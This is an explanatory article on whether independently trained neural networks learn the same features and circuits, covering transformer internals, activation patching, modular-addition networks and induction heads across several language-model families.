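# Do independently trained language models learn the same features and circuits?

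## What it means for two models to share a feature or a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. A language model such as GPT or Llama is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, the constants in those calculations, start as random numbers and change step by step during training until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, usually one model at a time. Universality is the claim that what they find in one model will also appear in separately trained models. Testing that claim requires defining some terms and deciding what counts as the same part in two different models.

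### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. For example, Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

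Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at earlier tokens and writing to it at a later one. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a head can carry information about "Tower" to "in", where the model predicts the next word. Each head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds the result back to the stream along its own direction. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

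After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. Because heads and neurons all add their outputs to the stream, researchers can treat each one as a separable unit, as *Weight Patching* (2026) does, and measure its share of the total.

### Features and circuits

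A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that input. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but say they have no definition of "feature" they are confident in, and work with one of three candidates. Without a settled definition, it is hard to count how many features two models share, because the count depends on where one feature stops and the next begins.

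A feature often doesn't have its own neuron. For example, InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In the simplest demonstration by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a tiny network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, it represented more than two, in directions that weren't all at right angles, which caused some interference between them. Two networks could therefore have the same features but distribute them across neurons differently, and comparing the networks neuron by neuron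 would miss the similarity.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that link them. In one of its examples, a neuron that responds to cars takes input from window features at the top of its field of view and wheel features at the bottom. Work on language models tends to use the word more loosely, for the path through heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does.

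Researchers show that a component belongs to a circuit by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component and look at what gets worse. If a model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", but not once a researcher switches off one head, that head matters for the task.

Activation patching runs the other way and restores something. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

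1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If the patched run yields "Paris" and the corrupted run did not, the component probably carries the relevant information. A common measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". For example, if the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run (invented numbers), patching has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost, a score of 0.5.

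The results of this procedure can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping in another landmark and adding random noise to the landmark's vector. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Two teams using different methods could therefore report different circuits for the same model. A reported difference between two models is weak evidence that their circuits differ unless both were studied with the same method.

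### The universality claim

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks, which it described as speculative. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The evidence came from vision models. Curve detectors (neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle) appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different designs. So did high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

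Olah and colleagues rightly called this evidence anecdotal. They said proper evidence would require carefully characterising several features, showing that those features form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlated activations would not be enough, because a neuron for fur texture and a neuron for dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs even though they compute different things.

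*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used correlation in the first attempt to measure whether independently trained networks learn the same features. The researchers trained four copies of an AlexNet-style network on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached similar accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

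One-to-one matching is a strict test, so poor matches beyond the earliest layers don't necessarily show that the networks represent different things. If one network uses six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another uses five, at least one neuron has no partner, even if both networks represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues therefore let several neurons in one network jointly predict a neuron in the other. Reasonably good predictions took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons span similar subspaces in different networks, while the individual neurons within those groups differ. For the third to fifth layers, even the joint predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues could not say whether the networks really differed there or their fitting method had failed.

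Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. Their experiments on small networks favoured the weak form. Every network used the same general method, but the specific features and circuits varied with the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights.

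Under the strong form, a circuit diagram of one model also describes the next. If only the weak form holds, researchers can carry over a list of possible solutions, but they must still examine the new model to see which of them it contains. The "common principles" in the weak form can also be vague enough to fit any model. For example, it is uninformative to say that two models both "use context to predict the next word". Chughtai and colleagues avoid this problem because they can write down the whole family of solutions for their task in advance, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

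### Why the weights themselves cannot be compared

The obvious way to compare two models of identical shape would be to lay their weights side by side and subtract. This fails, and a network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to see why:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)
output = 4h₁ + 5h₂

For x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the neurons give 9 and 1, and the output is 36 + 5 = 41. Now swap the neurons, and let each keep its own incoming and outgoing weights:

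h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
output = 5h₁ + 4h₂

The neurons now give 1 and 9, and the output is 5 + 36 = 41. The two networks also give the same output as each other on every other input, because they add the same terms in a different order, even though all six weights have changed. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a third network that outputs 45 where both original networks output 41.

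A layer with n neurons has n! such orderings (more than 3.6 million for ten neurons), and with random starting weights, training is no more likely to settle on one than another. *Convergent Learning* therefore matches neurons by their activity. This pairs the first neuron of the original network with the second neuron of the swapped one, because they have identical values on every input. Attention heads can also be reordered, so "head 4 in layer 3" identifies a head only within one model. The fourth head in another model's third layer may do something else.

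A researcher can reorder neurons without changing the model's output, but cannot mix them freely. Rotating the pair of values (9, 1) in the example by a quarter turn before the ReLU gives (−1, 9). ReLU changes that to (0, 9), and rotating it back gives (9, 0), so the output is 36 instead of 41. Because ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, it makes the individual neurons special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this a privileged basis.

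No activation function acts on the individual numbers in the residual stream. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream through a matrix and writes to it through another. One can therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to cancel the rotation, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set aside a rescaling step at the start of each layer, which they argue the neighbouring matrices can largely absorb.) So there is no reason to expect the 1,200th number in one model's stream to represent the same thing as the 1,200th number in another's. A direction that represents a feature in the first model has no known meaning in the second until someone fits a map between the two spaces. Rotation does preserve the distances between points and the angles between directions.

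Trained models depart somewhat from this picture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that individual coordinates of the stream have special significance in practice. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. This is little help in comparing models, because even if some coordinates are special in each model, the same coordinates need not carry the same features in both.

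### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Neither the weights nor the locations of components can settle whether two models share a feature or circuit, so the comparison needs another criterion. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence between models. It draws on neurophysiology, where researchers identify the same cell type in different animals even though no two animals have identical wiring.

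| Kind | The claim about two models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components in both compute the same thing | Each model has an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it |
| Developmental | The components form at a similar point in training | In both models the head appears after about 2 billion tokens of text |
| Positional | The components sit in a similar place, in absolute or relative terms | Layer 6 of 12 in one model and layer 12 of 24 in the other, both halfway up |
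| Relational | The components connect to others in the same way | In both models the induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | The components have a similar geometry in the weights or activations | Both models arrange the days of the week in a circle |

Trott holds that only the functional kind is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other four add confidence, and a researcher can learn something about what shapes a model from where they fail. On his reading, induction heads meet every kind except the configurational. Models can also match more closely on one kind than on another. In Trott's test, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at very consistent times during training but in less consistent places.

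Functional correspondence is the minimum standard, but it is still hard to establish. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Testing that requires ablation or patching in both models, and Trott acknowledges that his own test stopped at the attention patterns. The answer also depends on how precisely one describes the function. A fur detector and a dog detector correspond if the description is "responds to dog photographs", but not if it is any more precise. Configurational correspondence has to mean the same shape, or the same coordinates after the two models are aligned, because the swaps and rotations described above rule out requiring literally the same coordinates.

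How two models differ is a separate question from how their circuits correspond. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A new seed changes the initial parameters and often the order of the training data. A change of size alters the architecture but keeps its general design. A change of developer usually alters the architecture, data and training recipe together, and outsiders seldom know all the details. If a circuit recurs across ten seeds but does not appear in another company's model, the comparison doesn't show which of those changes was responsible.

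To be usable, a claim of universality must specify the kind of correspondence and the differences between models across which it holds. "Induction heads are universal" specifies neither. A researcher can check a claim such as "induction heads form at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes from one developer." Even then, the sample is still a problem, because developers release models for research or commercial reasons, not to represent the space of possible models, and most never publish a second version trained from a different random seed.

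Trott argues that even if automated tools could take apart each new model as it appears, researchers would still need a way to describe how all those models resemble one another. Such tools would also need each model's weights. Anyone can download and inspect Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, but outsiders can use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's flagship GPT models and Google's Gemini only through an interface. What outsiders can learn about the insides of those closed models, beyond what the companies choose to publish, depends on how much carries over from the models they can inspect.

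## Small networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Researchers can work out the entire algorithm used by some very small networks, so they can check exactly whether two of them compute an answer in the same way. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 is 2 instead of 9.

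### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the others. The network memorised the training pairs early, but only generalised to the unseen pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. The finished network converts addition into rotation, in three steps:

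1. The embedding places each input on a circle. For a modulus p, the number a becomes the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). The frequency k is the number of times the points go around the circle as a counts from 0 to p.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is the point for a + b.
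3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) and add up the results for several values of k. That sum is the logit for c.

For example, take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 lies on the circle. The last step then scores all seven candidates:

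| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The answer 2 scores highest because a + b − c is then 7, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. The margin between 2 and the next-best answer is therefore 0.38 with k = 1 alone and 3.5 with all three frequencies.

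A network that used only k = 1 and one that used only k = 2 would both answer 2, but the next-highest-scoring answers would be 1 and 3 in the first network and 5 and 6 in the second.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Ablating them reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it. These ablations are much stronger evidence than a correlation that the network relies on those frequencies, and few claims about large models have comparable evidence.

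### Other groups and other seeds

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another, called S₅. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order can change the result.

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the rotation algorithm to any finite group. Their version uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. Irreducible representations cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these are essentially sets of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, one set for each frequency, so choosing a representation generalises choosing a frequency. The proposed network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by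 the matrix for the inverse of each candidate c. The trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest when c is the correct answer. For rotation matrices the trace equals 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is twice the earlier formula.

"A Toy Model of Universality" studies MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five items (S₅) and of six, and the even permutations of five. The paper identifies which representations a network uses by correlating its logits with the trace that each representation predicts, then checks the result by ablation. In the S₅ network it examines most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

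By these measures, every network used circuits from the same family, but which ones it used varied with the seed. Across 50 seeds on S₅, the most common result was a pair of representations called "sign", which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard", a set of 4 × 4 matrices. Other seeds produced different or larger sets. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the simplest representations that solve the task, but the networks only tended to do so. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Changing the seed could change the circuits even when the architecture and training data were fixed, so these results rule out strong universality for this task.

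*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the variation to the random starting weights. In the two-layer networks it analyses, each neuron starts training with all frequencies present, and they compete. The frequency that wins depends on each one's initial size and how well its phases initially line up, both of which are set by the starting weights.

### Matrices or cosets

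Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same experimental setup for shuffles of five items (S₅) and six items (S₆), but reached a different conclusion about what the networks were doing. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, whose matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1.

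In their account, neurons test whether the answer belongs to a coset, which is a set obtained by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. A neuron for this coset tests whether two shuffles in a row move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place n to place 1. The card therefore ends up in place 1 only if m = n. The neuron's input is the sum of two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on m, and the second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on n. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when m = n. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

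Much of the evidence fits both accounts because the 25 yes-or-no answers, arranged in a 5 × 5 grid of ones and zeros, form a matrix representation of the shuffle. This representation contains the standard representation, so a network that only tests cosets can produce logits that correlate with the predicted traces, as Stander and colleagues prove. This may also be why Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrices from their network's activations almost exactly. Their result shows that the matrices can be read out of the activations, but not that the network computed them by multiplication.

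Three findings favour cosets:

- More than 99.2% of neurons had inputs that varied less once one looked within the cosets of some subgroup, and for most of them the variation within cosets was almost zero. The matrix account does not predict this.
- Neurons that tested the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that tested different but closely related subgroups, the correlation was −0.2%, even though those neurons often belonged to the same representation.
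- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value function gave perfect accuracy and lowered the loss. The coset account explains why. What matters is whether the two halves cancel, and ReLU outputs zero both when they cancel and when their sum is negative, whereas the absolute value is zero only when they cancel.

The absolute-value test is the most persuasive, because it changes the network and the coset account explains an otherwise odd result. The two accounts also differ on what counts as the same circuit. For one ten-element subgroup of S₅, the neurons concentrated on one representation in some runs and a different one in other runs. Under the matrix account these are different circuits, but Stander and colleagues say they behave identically. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether two runs had learned the same thing, even with access to every weight.

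Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later proposed a circuit intended to cover both accounts. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits their paper with unifying the two accounts and extends the representation analysis to longer sequences of elements from any finite group.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that some networks trained on modular addition use a method it calls the pizza instead of the rotation algorithm, which it calls the clock. Both methods first place the inputs on a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying quantities that depend on one input by quantities that depend on the other, and attention can do this. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints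 on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. This takes only additions and absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily.

The two methods produce different logits at a given frequency k:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. At k = 1, the clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks,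 accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in the embeddings and 91.4% with three, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

For the same pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. The first, distance irrelevance, ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct logit depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The second measures whether small changes to either input's embedding affect the logits in the same way, as they should in a pizza network.

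They then varied two hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), the network's width and its attention rate α. The attention rate blends constant attention that ignores the input (α = 0) with ordinary attention (α = 1). As α increased across training runs, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the pizza to the clock. The change came at a higher α in wider networks, probably because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary appeared to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

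These two algorithms covered only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34.31% placed the inputs on clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those for later work.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these networks all implement one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset (the set of numbers that share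 that remainder), and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 5 + 4, the numbers near the answer are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at k = 2. Only 2 is in both sets. Clock and pizza networks can both narrow down the answer this way, even though they implement the search differently.

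The account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs, clocks and pizzas. They also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy did not drop in most configurations. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. Single-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding don't fit the logarithmic pattern, because the number of frequencies they learn is about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

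The result supports weak universality more strongly than a finding that all these networks use circles would, but it doesn't support the strong form. The frequencies in the template are random, so the seed still determines the specific features. The template also doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

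In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that clock networks actually use the pizza algorithm. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for a single frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

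This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have almost the same geometry at that stage. They aren't interchangeable, though, because the networks that Zhong and colleagues measured still differed greatly in how much their correct logits depended on a − b. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) rather than a disc. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same solution, but doing so relaxes the definition of "same" to include a case that looked different.

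Networks can also appear to differ because of the mathematical tools used to analyse them. Earlier work suggested that networks trained on modular multiplication use a less orderly algorithm than those trained on addition, with nearly every frequency active. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with the frequencies suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, for example, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹, or 6. When the networks are analysed in terms of exponents, only a few frequencies remain and the algorithm reduces to addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, an image-generating model that adds numbers shown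 as pictures.

### From toy networks to language models

Whether these networks count as the same depends on how much detail the description includes, and the right amount depends on what one wants to predict. For a network that adds modulo 7 and whose internals no one has examined, the common template predicts that several frequencies will single out the correct answer. Predicting which wrong answer the network will rank second also requires knowing its frequencies, and predicting that its output will be less certain for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4 requires knowing how it combines the inputs. A safety researcher who wants to know when a model will fail may need the details that vary between seeds.

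These results offer only limited guidance about language models. Nanda and colleagues could test every possible input, but nobody can list every possible prompt to a language model or every possible solution. The small networks also learned a single task with an exact answer, while a language model learns ordinary addition alongside everything else in its training text, using components that may serve many purposes. Variation between seeds could therefore be larger or smaller in language models than in these networks.

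The disagreements are easier to generalise. Researchers had full access to tiny networks, a known task and centuries of relevant mathematics, yet they still misidentified the algorithm a network had learned or took one algorithm for two different ones. Similar mistakes are at least as likely when studying a large model.

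## Induction heads in models of every size and family

Some parts of a large language model are simple enough to recognise without reverse-engineering the rest. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds the last place the current token appeared and copies the token that came next. Researchers have tested dozens of transformers for induction heads, which makes these heads the most promising candidate for a circuit that every language model learns.

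### How the circuit copies

Take the sequence "plum desk river plum", with each word a single token. A model with an induction circuit will tend to predict "desk" next. The circuit needs at least two heads, in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "desk" now contains two pieces of information: the token here is "desk", and the token before it was "plum".
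2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the second "plum". Any head's attention depends on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches a key, computed at each earlier position. Here the query represents "plum" and the keys represent the preceding tokens, so the best match is at "desk".
3. The induction head copies "desk" from that position to the current one, which raises the logit of "desk".

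The same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in the training text, so the circuit differs from a memorised table of common phrases.

A model usually has several heads of each kind. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer to look up an image's label among examples in its context. They found three previous-token heads that fed the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern. When they trained the network with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but more slowly. Two models can contain the same circuit with different numbers of heads and different wiring. The relational correspondence that Trott describes holds between groups of heads rather than individual pairs.

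### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from ordinary phrases. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct earlier position:

score = (1/N) × the sum of attention from position i to position i − N + 1, for i = N + 1 to 2N

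For example, "plum desk river plum desk river" has N = 3. The second "plum" (position 4) should attend to "desk" (position 2), the second "desk" to "river" (position 3), and the second "river" to the "plum" after the first "river" (position 4). If the three tokens put 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention on those positions in a hypothetical head, the head's score is the average, 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

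The score measures only where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this test, also required that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to. Many later papers report only the attention score, which correlated highly with the logit measure in the models studied in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

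### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers of different sizes and designs through training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict later text. They measured it as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

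In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training and was nearly the same in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period as the abrupt rise. One-layer models never formed induction heads and showed no such rise.

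The changes in individual predictions also fit how induction heads work. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models improved at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs two layers because its keys must contain information about the preceding token. They removed this need by letting each head blend a position's key with the key before it. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning than the fact that both appear at the same time in training.

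They rated the strength of their evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

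The evidence is weaker for larger models because the researchers ablated heads only in the smaller ones. For the large models, they had about 15 snapshots from all of training, so two events could look simultaneous when they were not. Induction heads might also form because models learn to combine information across layers in general, which would produce other useful circuits at the same time.

The 34 models were Anthropic's own. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so induction heads are one of the few mechanisms that researchers have documented in both closed models and other developers' open models, although these 34 models predate Claude.

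### Other families, other sizes

Previous-token heads, the first half of the circuit, recur very regularly. Trott measured attention to the preceding token in ten English stories, using Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released with snapshots from throughout training. He tested nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all 36 models, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models and snapshots. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads were stronger.

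The heads' locations were less regular. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest induction heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. A researcher could use one Pythia model to predict when another will develop these heads, but would still have to search the new model to find them.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families for induction heads. The highest prefix-matching score in each model was between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. He then removed the top-scoring head from each model and measured how well the model could still complete a copied sequence. Removing it did significantly more damage than removing random heads in only three models: OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

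The heads may still be useful in the other five. In the network that Singh and colleagues trained, the strongest induction head alone solved about 98% of the problems, and so did the network without that head, because the weaker heads made up for it. Removing one head can therefore have little effect even when the model depends on induction heads.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, ablated many heads at once in larger models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word at index 250. A model that uses induction should favour the word that followed it the first time. The table gives that word's probability, averaged over 5,000 random orders, in the instruction-tuned versions (trained further to follow requests).

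| Model | 1 induction head ablated | 100 induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42% | 0.018% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065% | 0.060% |

Ablating random heads instead of induction heads usually raised the probability. The result supports a causal role for induction heads in three of the four families. Llama barely favoured the next word even before ablation, so ablation could remove little of that preference. Before instruction tuning, Mistral tended to repeat the final word itself, and it shifted to the following word only after tuning.

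In a second test, the models had to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. Llama and Qwen could do this, and ablating induction heads hurt their performance more than ablating random heads did. Llama's flat result in the first test therefore doesn't mean that it lacks induction heads. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably, and Qwen is the only one of the four models with a clear effect in both tests.

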